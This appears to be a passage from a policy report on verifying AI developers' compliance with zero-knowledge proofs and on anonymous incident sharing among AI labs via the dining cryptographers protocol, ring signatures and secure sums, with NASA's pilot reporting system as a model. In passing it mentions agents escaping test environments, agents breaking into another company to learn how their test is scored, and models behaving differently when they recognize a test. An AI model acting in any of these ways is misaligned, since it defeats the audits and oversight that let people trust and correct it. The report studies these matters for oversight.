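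A proof that some hidden model produced an answer is worth little by itself, because the developer could have used any model. As Lycklama and colleagues explain, the proof has to refer to a particular model, and a commitment provides the link. This pattern, commit-and-prove, has three steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It proves a property of the weights inside that commitment, such as the model's score on a test.
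3. After release, it proves that the committed model produced the answers users receive.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurer that decides claims with a secret model. An auditor checks a proof of the model's accuracy. If the insurer rejects a claim, the customer can later check that the decision came from the model that passed the audit.

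With earlier methods, linking the proof to the commitment took over 90 percent of the prover's time for some larger models. Artemis, a method by Lycklama and colleagues, reduced the overhead of this step for VGG, an image classifier, from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

### How long a proof takes

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the latest proving times published as of November. They include results from *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), which proves whole generated answers, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proves how well a hidden model does on an auditor's test. The systems ran on different hardware and with different security settings, so the times give a rough sense of scale but can't be used to rank the systems.

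| System | What it proves | Model | Reported time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over a 2,048-token prompt | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | A whole answer | GPT-2 (124 million) | 174 tokens a minute | Server CPU |
| DeepProve | A whole answer | Gemma 3 (270 million) | 86 tokens a minute | Server CPU |
| Attestable | Model output | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |
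| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | Result on a 512-token test | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, main operations only | One A100 GPU |

Checking is much faster than proving. DeepProve's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check, for example.

Attestable, a startup that announced its prover in August, reported about 37 times DeepProve's speed on a model more than 100 times as large. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* noted that the company had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not assess whether its proofs were sound, and had released nothing that would let them repeat the test. If the figure holds up, it removes most of the objection that proving a model's answers is too slow. Until others can examine the system, a regulator would be unwise to write a rule that depends on it.

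Xia and colleagues also ran six provers themselves and found limits that the headline times don't reflect. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, though it finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a fine-tuning step as a GPU takes to run it. One reason is that AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. Another is that the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes, so the prover has to process them one layer at a time.

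At such speeds, most of these systems could not prove every answer a popular chatbot gives, but an audit can test just a sample. If an auditor tested a 13-billion-parameter model on 10,000 short prompts, at 131 seconds each, the proofs would take about 364 GPU-hours and cost roughly $730 at $2 an hour. The 131-second figure, from zkLLMPoT, leaves out some operations, and frontier models are much larger, but even a cost 1,000 times higher would be manageable for a company with yearly revenue above $500 million. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, while methods that need less computation may be enough elsewhere.

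A developer could also show that it is still using the certified model by committing to all its answers and then proving only a few that an outsider chooses at random. Even if a proof took 10,000 times as much computation as the answer, proving one answer in a million would add only 1 percent to the total. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces the full proof as well. The provider commits to a record of the calculation in a Merkle tree and opens randomly chosen parts of it. Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

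The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December may be a more serious problem than speed. DeepProve uses pairing-based commitments, and pairing-based cryptography is on the NSA's list of methods to look for. zkLLM and VeriLoRA use a curve designed for pairings. Anyone who can break those curves may be able to prove false statements about a model. Hash-based proofs avoid elliptic curves, but Xia and colleagues found no hash-based prover that can handle a large language model from start to finish. They compared the two kinds of commitment on a single block of a language model. The hash-based version made the proof about seven times larger and cut proving time by a third. The comparison also changed the arithmetic, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the commitment, but it gives no reason to think that switching would be too slow.

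### A design for proving a whole training run

A law that applies above a certain amount of training compute requires a different kind of proof, about a process that runs for months on thousands of chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of roughly 500,000 times, which would turn a $100 million training run into a $50 trillion one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who cite that estimate, put the overhead of their own design at about 2 to 10 percent. The design works like this:

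1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that commits it to a private specification of the procedure, the training data and the model's starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which ties the commitment to a real computation.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain. Devices on the network between the machines separately record the traffic.
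4. The auditor, which committed to a random number of its own before training began, signs the end of the chain and then opens that number. The number determines which steps, layers and values the auditor will check.
5. For each chosen step, the developer reloads the stored weights and runs the step again. It proves that the chosen values match the published hashes and follow from the specification.
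6. Each proof also updates a running total, such as the number of computing operations so far. If the total passes a limit that the developer committed to at the start, it can't produce a valid proof.

The auditor's number stays hidden until the chain is complete, so the developer can't behave well only on the steps the auditor will check. The auditor also can't choose which steps to check after studying the record. It never sees the specification, but it can work out the model's number of layers and rough size.

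Earlier systems convert a model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This design checks the chips' own arithmetic, which rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a chip kept three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. Freivalds' shortcut adds the numbers in a different order, so it would reject honest work. The auditor checks individual values instead. If 1 percent of the values in a matrix are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

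For the same reason, a rerun matches the original only if the chips add numbers in the same order both times. Ordinary training software doesn't guarantee this, and enforcing a fixed order accounts for most of the design's overhead.

| Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Repeatable training: 1.6 to 8.2 percent slower | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing: 0.5 to 1.5 percent | Estimated for improved software; the current version adds 1.6 to 3.3 percent |
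| Total: about 2 to 10 percent | Projected for a 405-billion-parameter model |
| Proof of one full step: 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Deployable proof of concept: about 36 months | Forecast |

The main measurement thus comes from a model about one fifty-eighth the size of the target. The slowdown also grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6 percent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 percent at 8,192. Large runs often split each layer across several chips, and the settings that make such runs repeatable reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss but have not built it yet.

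They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust the weights after each batch. Nobody has produced such a proof in the chips' own arithmetic, even for a model with a million parameters, and they accept that failing to do so would force a redesign. Another problem is faulty hardware, which they expect to cause 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size. Each error looks just like tampering, so these faults could make an honest developer fail a check or give a dishonest one an excuse.

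The 36-month timeline would end in mid-2029, compared with a timeline of six to ten years for specialized verification chips. The shorter timeline looks optimistic because it assumes coordinated progress on all these problems. The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, runs across several data centers, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token, all of which frontier developers now rely on. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so this version could not certify the total that the law's threshold applies to.

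Proving less accounts for most of the gap between an overhead of 500,000 times and one of 10 percent. By the paper's arithmetic, sampling values makes the proof of a single step roughly 100,000 times smaller, and the auditor then checks only some of the steps. As a result, the regulator gives up certainty. If 1 percent of the steps in a run broke the rules, a check of 1,000 random steps would miss them all with a probability of about 0.00004. But if only one step in 100,000 did, the same check would have a 1 percent chance of finding a violation. Proving 1,000 steps in full would cost about $14 million, more than the projected overhead of a $100 million run. The paper's budget of $326,000 covers 10 full steps and about 10,600 narrower checks.

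Random checks of training steps are probably enough to enforce a compute threshold, because a developer can't hide a large amount of extra training in a few steps. If it trained on twice the data it had declared, half the steps would use examples outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit of compute alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000. A ban on a particular kind of training data would be much harder to enforce if a few steps on that data were enough to cause harm.

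### Which duties a developer could prove

A developer can prove only statements that a computer can evaluate. Some duties and safety claims are already stated that way, or easily could be.

| Duty or claim | Can a developer state it as a computation? |
|---|---|
| Training used less than 10^26 operations | Yes, for a run it has declared |
| Training data came only from approved sources | Yes, once someone has approved and labeled the sources |
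| The model in use is the one an auditor tested | Yes |
| The model scored below a set level on a test of dangerous skills | Yes, if a program can do the scoring |
| The developer reported an incident within 15 days of discovering it | Partly; it can prove the time between two log entries, but not when its staff knew |
| An event showed materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| The developer's mitigations were adequate | No |

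*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how a developer can prove that it fine-tuned a model only on permitted examples and within set quotas, without showing the verifier the examples. The proof fails if the developer uses a forbidden example, exceeds a quota or skips an update.

No similar check exists for whether a mitigation is "adequate", which depends on who might attack the model, what they could do with it and how much risk society should accept. A regulator could instead require the model to refuse, for example, 99 percent of a list of dangerous requests, and the developer could prove that it does. The proof would not show whether 99 percent was enough or whether the list contained the right requests.

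In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study a formal version of this limit for computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgment, a physical experiment or the web. They prove, in a standard idealized model of hash functions, that no method can provide zero-knowledge proofs for all such computations, even if the prover and verifier can run for much longer than the computation itself. However, if the source signs each of its answers, every such computation has an efficient zero-knowledge proof, assuming only a secure hash function.

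A developer could use this by asking outside experts to review its mitigations and sign their verdicts. It could then prove to the state that an approved expert had judged every mitigation adequate before release, without revealing the mitigations or the experts' reasoning. The state would still have to trust the experts as intermediaries.

Scaramuzza and colleagues divide the work in a similar way in ZKMLOps, their software framework for auditing AI systems. A software architect and a machine-learning engineer first specify the audit's purpose, the stage it concerns (preparing data, training, use, or monitoring after release), the item to check and the proof system. The framework then stores the items, runs the prover and tracks the audit. It might, for example, prove that an approved model generated a particular result from approved input. An auditor treats this proof as one piece of evidence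 and decides separately whether the company complied with the law. The framework added a small and stable overhead in tests on models up to MobileNet-v2, an image classifier far smaller than any frontier model. ZKMLOps proves less than a proof of compliance would, but it fits laws like SB 53 better because it leaves the legal judgment to people.

### Certified models that fail on new data

Even when a rule is easy to state as a computation, a regulator may not learn what it wants to know from the proof. In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that a company could certify a model as over 99 percent accurate on an auditor's data even though the model scored under 30 percent on fresh data of the same kind. The company in their experiments did not need to break the cryptography, because it knew the test data before it committed to a model and could prepare one that did well only on that data.

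The proof in such an audit establishes that the committed model got a certain score on a particular set of records. It does not cover records that the model has not yet seen, which are the ones the regulator cares about. Also proving that the model was trained correctly would not help, because the company did train it correctly, but on manipulated data. Common statistical tests comparing the training data with the test data did not detect the manipulation either. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has the same limit, since a developer could follow its committed specification exactly and still have chosen the data in bad faith.

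Most of these experiments used decision trees, simple models that sort records through a series of threshold questions, on datasets such as credit and census records. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, so the figures of 99 and 30 percent can't be used to predict results for a language model. But the flaw in the guarantee doesn't depend on the type of model. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found that three were vulnerable and three more would be if they used public test data, as their designers had suggested.

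The remedy is to make the company commit before it sees the challenge, as in the proof with the private key. The company commits to its model, the auditor draws new test data at random, and the company proves its score on that data. This makes the test data independent of the model and its training data. Liang and colleagues use the same order for language models in zkLLMPoT. The auditor says what it will measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test texts only after that.

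With independent data, the regulator can draw conclusions about new cases. Suppose it allows a model errors in at most 5 percent of cases. It tests the committed model on 10,000 random cases and accepts up to 7 percent errors. The chance that it accepts a model whose true error rate is above 9 percent is then at most 2e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = 2e^−8, or about 0.07 percent. The same limit applies to the chance that it rejects a model that meets the 5 percent standard. Halving these margins of two percentage points would require four times as many cases.

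The auditor can normally use each test set only once, because the company sees it during the audit. So the auditor has to collect new data for each audit, hide the test cases with secure multiparty computation, or keep testing on real users' data. Collecting 10,000 new insurance claims would be fairly easy because they are plentiful, but writing 10,000 new expert questions about biological weapons would be slow and expensive.

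The calculation also assumes that new cases resemble the test cases. This is reasonable for insurance claims but much less reasonable for attacks on a frontier model, because people trying to misuse a model will look for the requests it handles worst. A model that can recognize a test may also behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, and using new test questions does not prevent that.

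## How developers could report without revealing which of them is speaking

A regulator that checks a zero-knowledge proof knows whose model it is certifying but never sees the model. After an accident, by contrast, a developer might be willing to tell regulators and rivals exactly how its agents got out of a test environment, as long as nobody could tell which company was reporting.

### Who paid for dinner

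*The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988) explains its protocol with a story. Three cryptographers are at dinner when the waiter tells them that someone has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. The payer is either one of the three or the NSA. The cryptographers respect each other's right to pay in secret, but they want to know whether it was the NSA.

Each pair of cryptographers flips a coin behind a menu, so each cryptographer sees two of the three coins. Each then says aloud whether they landed on the same side or different sides. If one of the cryptographers paid, he says the opposite of what he sees. Two people see each coin, so if everyone tells the truth, the number who say "different" is zero or two. An odd number therefore means one of the cryptographers paid, and neither of the other two can tell who it was.

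Three AI labs could use the same method to find out whether any of them had a serious incident this week. Each pair of labs shares a random bit, called a pairwise key. In this example, k12 = 1, k13 = 0 and k23 = 1, and only lab 2 had an incident. Each lab adds its two keys and takes the remainder after division by 2, an operation written ⊕. It then announces the result, flipping it first if it had an incident.

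| | Combined keys | Incident? | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | k12 ⊕ k13 = 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 | No | 1 |
| Lab 2 | k12 ⊕ k23 = 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Lab 3 | k13 ⊕ k23 = 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 | No | 1 |

The combined result is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1, so there was an incident.

Lab 1 knows that it did not report, but it can't work out whether lab 2 or lab 3 did, because it does not know k23. If k23 is 1, lab 2 should have announced 0, so it must have flipped its bit. If k23 is 0, lab 2 was right to announce 1, so lab 3 must have flipped its bit. Both values of k23 are equally likely, so lab 1 has no reason to suspect one more than the other. An outsider who holds no keys can't rule out lab 1 either.

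If lab 3 also had an incident, it would announce 0 instead of 1. The combined result would be 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0, the same as if no lab had reported an incident. Any even number of reports cancel in this way. Labs 2 and 3 would both notice, because each reported an incident but the result was 0. Chaum suggests that they each wait a random number of rounds and try again.

For any number of labs, let m_i be 1 if lab i has something to report and 0 if not. Lab i announces

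a_i = m_i ⊕ (the sum of all keys that lab i holds).

Every key belongs to exactly two labs, so it enters the grand total twice and disappears:

a_1 ⊕ a_2 ⊕ … ⊕ a_n = m_1 ⊕ m_2 ⊕ … ⊕ m_n.

### What colluders can learn

Chaum also proved that if some members pool their keys against the others, they learn only the combined input of each anonymity set. These sets can be found by drawing each lab as a point and each key as a line between two points, then erasing every line whose key the colluders know. Labs that are still connected, directly or through other labs, form an anonymity set.

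Once the inputs of m labs are fixed, the unknown keys give every pattern of announcements with the right total the same probability, 1/2^(m−1), whichever lab reported. With three labs, for example, the keys have eight possible settings, and exactly two of them produce the announcements 1, 1, 1, whether the reporter was lab 1, 2 or 3. The announcements therefore give no evidence about which lab reported, even to someone with unlimited computing power. A reader who already had good reason to suspect lab 2 will still suspect it.

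Suppose five labs take part, each pair shares a key, and the regulator persuades labs 1, 2 and 3 to hand over their keys. The regulator still lacks k45, the key that labs 4 and 5 share, so all it can learn about their messages is m_4 ⊕ m_5. If this is 1, the regulator knows that one of the two reported, but not which; if it is 0, either both reported or neither did.

If lab 4 also colludes, no protocol could protect lab 5, because the other four labs could work out its input by comparing their own inputs with the combined result. The labs that cooperate with the regulator also give up their own anonymity to it.

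The labs could save effort by sharing keys only with their two neighbors in a circle, but any lab's two neighbors could then combine their keys to identify its messages. For five labs, this would only reduce the number of keys from ten to five, which is too small a saving to justify the risk.

### From one bit to a full report

A computer stores text as bits, so the labs can send a report by running the protocol once for each bit. The sender flips its result wherever the report has a 1. A 2,000-byte report holds about 300 words, which is ample for the "short and plain statement" that California's form requires. It takes 16,000 rounds, but the labs can compute them all at once and each announce a single 2,000-byte block.

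Two labs that sent text at the same time would garble each other's reports. Chaum's solution is to let senders reserve time slots anonymously:

1. The labs first run the protocol on a reservation block of, say, 1,024 bits. A lab that wants to report flips one bit in a position it picks at random.
2. Suppose lab 2 flips position 310 and lab 4 flips position 87. The combined block has a 1 in each of those positions and 0 everywhere else.
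3. Everyone can now see that two reports are coming. Lab 4 recognizes the first 1 as its own and takes the first slot. Lab 2 takes the second.
4. In each slot, all five labs announce 2,000 bytes, which combine to give the report.

If both labs had picked the same position, their flips would have canceled out, and each would have seen that its reservation was missing and tried again. Even if all five labs wanted to report in the same week, the chance that at least two would pick the same position is just under 1 percent.

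Five labs need 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairwise keys. Their announcements for one report total 5 × 2,000 bytes = 10 kilobytes, and the reservation block adds less than 1 kilobyte. This is much less data than a typical photo, so traffic is not an obstacle at this scale.

Keys are more of a nuisance because the labs can use each random bit only once. With five slots a week, each lab would need about 2 megabytes of keys a year. Chaum suggested that each pair toss the coins in advance and exchange the results on an optical disk. Today, a representative of each lab could bring a memory stick to a yearly meeting. The labs could instead agree on short keys over the internet and stretch them with a pseudorandom generator, but their anonymity would then rest on a hardness assumption. If they used one of the elliptic curves that have been in doubt since December, someone who had saved the traffic might be able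 to identify the sender of every past report. A yearly meeting seems better, since each lab needs so little key material.

In *A 2-Round Anonymous Veto Protocol*, Hao and Zieliński (2009) blame pairwise keys for the limited practical use of the dining cryptographers protocol. The number of keys grows with the square of the membership, so a network of 1,000 people would need 499,500. The AI industry is unusual in having few enough developers for this not to matter.

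The protocol requires every lab to announce a block in every round, including weeks when it has nothing to report, because a lab that took part only after an accident would give itself away. If one lab is absent, its keys don't cancel and nobody can read the result. Every lab must also receive the same announcements. Waidner points out in *Unconditional Sender and Recipient Untraceability in Spite of Active Attacks* that Chaum's guarantee depends on a reliable broadcast network. The labs could post signed blocks on a public register, like the one for the roots of their safety logs.

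Chaum describes two additions that would be useful for incident reports. The sender can encrypt its report with the regulator's public key, so that rivals see that someone has reported but can't read the text. This protects trade secrets but gives the other labs no warning. The sender can also include a new public key in its first message and sign later messages with the matching private key. The regulator could then post follow-up questions, such as those on Arnold and Llerena's list of what an investigator would ask, and know that the answers came from the same lab without learning which one it was.

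Old keys are a risk because anyone who obtains all of lab 2's keys for a round can remove them from its announcement and see what it sent. Chaum saw some value in this, since a court could order everyone to reveal their keys after, for instance, a threatening message. A lab that fears lawsuits would want every member to delete its keys after each round, though this would make it harder to find out who had spoiled a round.

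### Signatures, vetoes and sums

Three related methods reveal different things and require different amounts of cooperation.

| Method | What readers learn | What stays hidden | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining cryptographers | The full report | Which lab sent it | Every lab, in every round |
| Ring signature | The full report | Which of the named labs signed it | Only the sender |
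| Anonymous veto | Whether at least one lab answered yes | Which labs did, and how many | Every lab, with two announcements each |
| Secure sum | The total | Each lab's own number | Every lab |

A ring signature proves that one member of a named group signed a message, without revealing which one. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, in *How to Leak a Secret*, use the example of a cabinet minister who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary signature would identify the minister, and with an unsigned note the journalist couldn't tell whether it came from a minister at all.

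Their method works with RSA keys. Anyone can scramble a number with a lab's public key, but only that lab can unscramble it. To sign on behalf of a ring of five, lab 2 does the following:

1. It hashes the report. The hash sets the rule for linking five scrambled numbers in a chain.
2. It picks a random starting value for the chain. It also picks a random number for each of the other four labs and scrambles it with that lab's public key.
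3. It calculates which scrambled number in its own position would make the chain end on its starting value, closing the ring.
4. It unscrambles that number with its private key. It then publishes the report, the starting value, the five public keys and the five unscrambled numbers.

To check the signature, a reader scrambles the five numbers again and confirms that the ring closes. Only someone with at least one of the private keys could have made it close. But all five numbers look equally random, so no amount of computing power would reveal whose private key was used.

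The other four labs don't have to agree to the ring signature, or even know about it. A lab could therefore send a ring-signed report even if its rivals refused to run a joint protocol, as long as they had published suitable keys for some other purpose. The method is also efficient enough for rings of hundreds of members.

But the signature doesn't hide the network that lab 2 sends the report from, so Rivest and colleagues assume that the signer also uses an anonymizer, a service that strips out the sender's address. Chaum's protocol doesn't need one because every lab transmits in every round. Readers also can't tell whether two ring-signed reports come from one lab or two, which makes the reports a poor basis for counting how many companies have a problem. And if someone broke one lab's key, they could sign false reports in the ring's name, though past signers would remain hidden.

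An anonymous veto answers a single yes-or-no question. The labs might ask each week whether any of them had seen a model deceive its developer outside a test, and investigate only if the answer was yes. The arithmetic of Pedersen's scheme, with remainders after division by 23, is enough to show how the protocol by Hao and Zieliński works:

1. Labs 1, 2 and 3 pick the secret numbers 2, 3 and 5. They publish 4^2, 4^3 and 4^5, which leave 16, 18 and 12.
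2. Each lab multiplies together the published values of the labs before it and divides by those of the labs after it. Lab 2, for example, divides 16 by 12 and gets 9, because 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16. Lab 1 gets 18 and lab 3 gets 12.
3. A lab whose answer is no raises its value to the power of its secret number. If all three answer no, they announce 18^2, 9^3 and 12^5, which leave 2, 16 and 18. The product is 576, which leaves 1.
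4. A lab whose answer is yes uses a new random number as the power instead. If lab 2 picks 7, it announces 9^7, which leaves 4. The product is now 2 × 4 × 18 = 144, which leaves 6.

A final result of 1 means that every lab answered no, and any other result means that at least one answered yes. With numbers of realistic size, the chance that two yeses cancel is negligible. Each lab also gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the powers it used, the same kind of proof it can use to show that it holds a private key. The labs need no pairwise keys and never have to meet.

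This convenience weakens their secrecy. Anyone who can find discrete logarithms can recover lab 2's secret number from its first announcement, calculate that lab 2 would have announced 16 for a no, and see that it announced 4 instead. Chaum's protocol doesn't have this weakness when the labs exchange keys by hand.

*PriVeto*, by Bag, Azad and Hao, describes two smaller problems. After the round, lab 2 can replace its 4 with 16, see that the product becomes 1, and conclude that neither of its rivals had an incident. The lab that announces last can also calculate the result before anyone else and change its answer. *PriVeto* fixes both problems by making the labs commit to their answers in the first of the two announcements. *Anonymous voting by two-round public discussion*, by Hao and Ryan (2010), extends the original protocol to count votes, so it could show how many labs had answered yes.

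A secure sum handles larger numbers. It can work much like Chaum's protocol, with ordinary addition in place of ⊕. Suppose labs 1, 2 and 3 had 3, 2 and 0 incidents, and all numbers wrap around at 100. Labs 1 and 2 share the random number 40, labs 1 and 3 share 17, and labs 2 and 3 share 88. In each pair, the lower-numbered lab adds the shared value and the other subtracts it.

- Lab 1 announces 3 + 40 + 17 = 60.
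- Lab 2 announces 2 − 40 + 88 = 50.
- Lab 3 announces 0 − 17 − 88 = −105, which wraps around to 95.

The announcements add up to 205, which wraps around to 5, the correct total. *Reduce to the Max* (2011) describes a simple method from the same family and lists security incident records as one use. The method assumes that participants are honest but curious, so it does not protect against a lab that enters a false count. Labs that publish Pedersen commitments to their counts could add up the random numbers used in those commitments in a similar way.

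### A trial with real companies

Companies have already used secure sums to pool data about security failures. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform built at MIT that measures losses from cyberattacks across a group of firms. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on numbers without decrypting them. Each firm uploads its records in encrypted form, and the platform adds them up. Every firm then uses its own secret key to help decrypt the totals. The researchers never see an individual firm's data.

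MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reported that seven companies contributed data on 50 incidents, though the researchers' later work puts the number of firms at six. The companies averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in yearly revenue. For each incident, they recorded which of nearly 200 standard security measures had failed. Failing to stop malware, allowing communication over unauthorized ports, and managing security logs badly each accounted for more than $1 million in losses. The finding about ports was a surprise because every firm said it already blocked them. A company looking only at its own records could easily have dismissed such a loss as bad luck.

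The prototype was crude. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that staff had to enter data by hand at terminals with no network connection, that the system could only count and add, and that it relied on a central party to combine the keys and data. One firm also formatted its data wrongly. A researcher in an ordinary study would spot and correct such a mistake, but here nobody could see the entries.

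*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes a later, larger trial, which used the platform to collect data from 25 American firms with combined yearly revenue of more than $23 billion. All were members of one industry's information-sharing organization. The firms rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported incidents between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost them more than $5,000. For each incident, they could blame up to five of the measures. The platform now checked each file before accepting it.

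It released 161 figures for the whole group and none for any single firm. Some showed how losses were distributed, which a system can compute even if it can only add. Each firm enters a 1 in the column for the right range, such as $50,000 to $500,000, and a 0 in the others, and the column totals give the distribution. AI labs could count incidents in the same way, with columns for how an agent escaped or how many hours passed before anyone noticed.

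This is fairly good evidence that firms in one industry will share embarrassing data if nobody can see their individual entries, but it applies only partly to AI. Cyberattacks that exploit an open port are common, so 25 firms can learn something from their average cost. A handful of AI labs may have only a few serious incidents a year, each unlike the others. A sum also covers only what its designers thought to ask about. Before July 2026, a form for AI incidents might well have had no column for agents that break into another company to find out how their test is scored. Labs need to be able to send text to report incidents that the form's designers didn't anticipate.

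### Early warning without blame

Other labs can use a warning without knowing who sent it. If one lab's agents escape through a flaw in software that its rivals also use, the rivals need to know about the flaw. The company's name matters mainly for assigning responsibility, which would be done through the mandatory reports rather than the anonymous channel.

Developers could use an anonymous channel alongside formal reports. A lab in California could warn its rivals anonymously on the day it discovered an incident and file its formal report within the 15 days the law allows. The regulator would probably recognize the incident, but rivals could not tell from the channel which lab had it. The channel would be most useful for near misses and for events like the July break-in, which developers arguably don't have to report.

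Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that sharing incidents and near misses would help labs avoid repeating each other's mistakes, but that fear of an antitrust case may deter them, even if the fear is unfounded. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes that the group has published very few details of how the sharing works. Anonymity might ease the antitrust worry a little, since a nameless report is less useful for tracking a particular competitor. The worry would remain, though, because the labs would still be exchanging information, some of which could be commercially sensitive.

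For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all the measures they considered. When one organization discovers a failure, others often don't learn of it until it happens again, and a warning is useful only for a short time because AI systems change within months. The projects that Gekker and colleagues propose include "privacy-preserving incident sharing mechanisms", which would use anonymization, aggregation and access controls to let companies share details without exposing proprietary information.

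That call does not specify a protocol. No published proposal appears to apply Chaum's protocol itself to AI developers, so the three-lab and five-lab examples here only illustrate what it could do.

The closest idea to anonymous reporting is the "Responsible Pioneer Protocol", which conceals how far ahead a lab is. Paul Bricman of the startup Straumli AI outlined it for labs that would like to be more cautious but fear falling behind. It builds on Yao's millionaires' problem, a cryptographic puzzle in which two people find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. A lab would learn whether any competitor was more than, for example, 10 percent ahead on some agreed measure, without any lab disclosing its score. Bricman hopes labs would find it easier to take their time if they knew nobody was far ahead.

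The idea was sketched in a talk, and there was no paper on it at the time. One difficulty is that a yes gives the lab that asked a new reason to hurry. A yes might still be less harmful than a rumor, since labs that know nothing may assume the worst, but the protocol would reduce the pressure to race only when the race was already close.

A lab could also work out the best rival's score by entering false scores and comparing the answers. Suppose it enters a score of 60 and learns that no rival is above 66. If it then enters 50 and learns that some rival is above 55, the best rival's score must lie between 55 and 66. A few more questions would narrow the range to a single point. The protocol would therefore need to limit how often a lab could ask and require it to enter its true score. To show that its score was true, a lab could commit to its model, run an auditor's test on it, and prove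 in zero knowledge that the number it entered was the result.

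## The case for a trusted intermediary or trusted hardware

Developers need pairwise keys and zero-knowledge proofs only if they can't find anyone they trust with their data. An organization that read every report, removed the names and passed on the lessons would do most of what Chaum's protocol does. It could also call the sender to ask what happened, and keep working in a week when one lab failed to take part. Aviation has had an organization like this for 50 years.

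### How NASA handles reports from pilots

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

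The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines, opened a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that another organization had to receive the reports. NASA had no power to punish anyone in aviation, so it took over as a neutral party in April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

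NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong. The top of the form, called the identification strip, has the sender's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, they can alert an organization with the authority to fix it, without naming the sender.
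3. The analysts group reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the sender to clarify details.
4. They remove everything that identifies the sender and return the strip, which serves as a receipt.
5. They destroy the original and put the edited version in a public database.

The analysts remove companies' names as well as people's (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*), and they make dates and times less specific. Someone who knows aviation, rather than software, reads each account and judges which details would identify the sender.

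The sender can use the receipt to avoid a penalty from the FAA. If the FAA later finds that the sender broke a rule, it imposes no fine or license suspension as long as four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the sender in violation during the previous five years. And the sender must be able to prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it. NASA keeps no copy of the receipt, so only the sender can supply that proof. Showing the receipt is a little like opening a commitment, because the sender alone decides whether to reveal it.

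NASA doesn't keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. It forwards them to the relevant agency with the reporter's name still attached.

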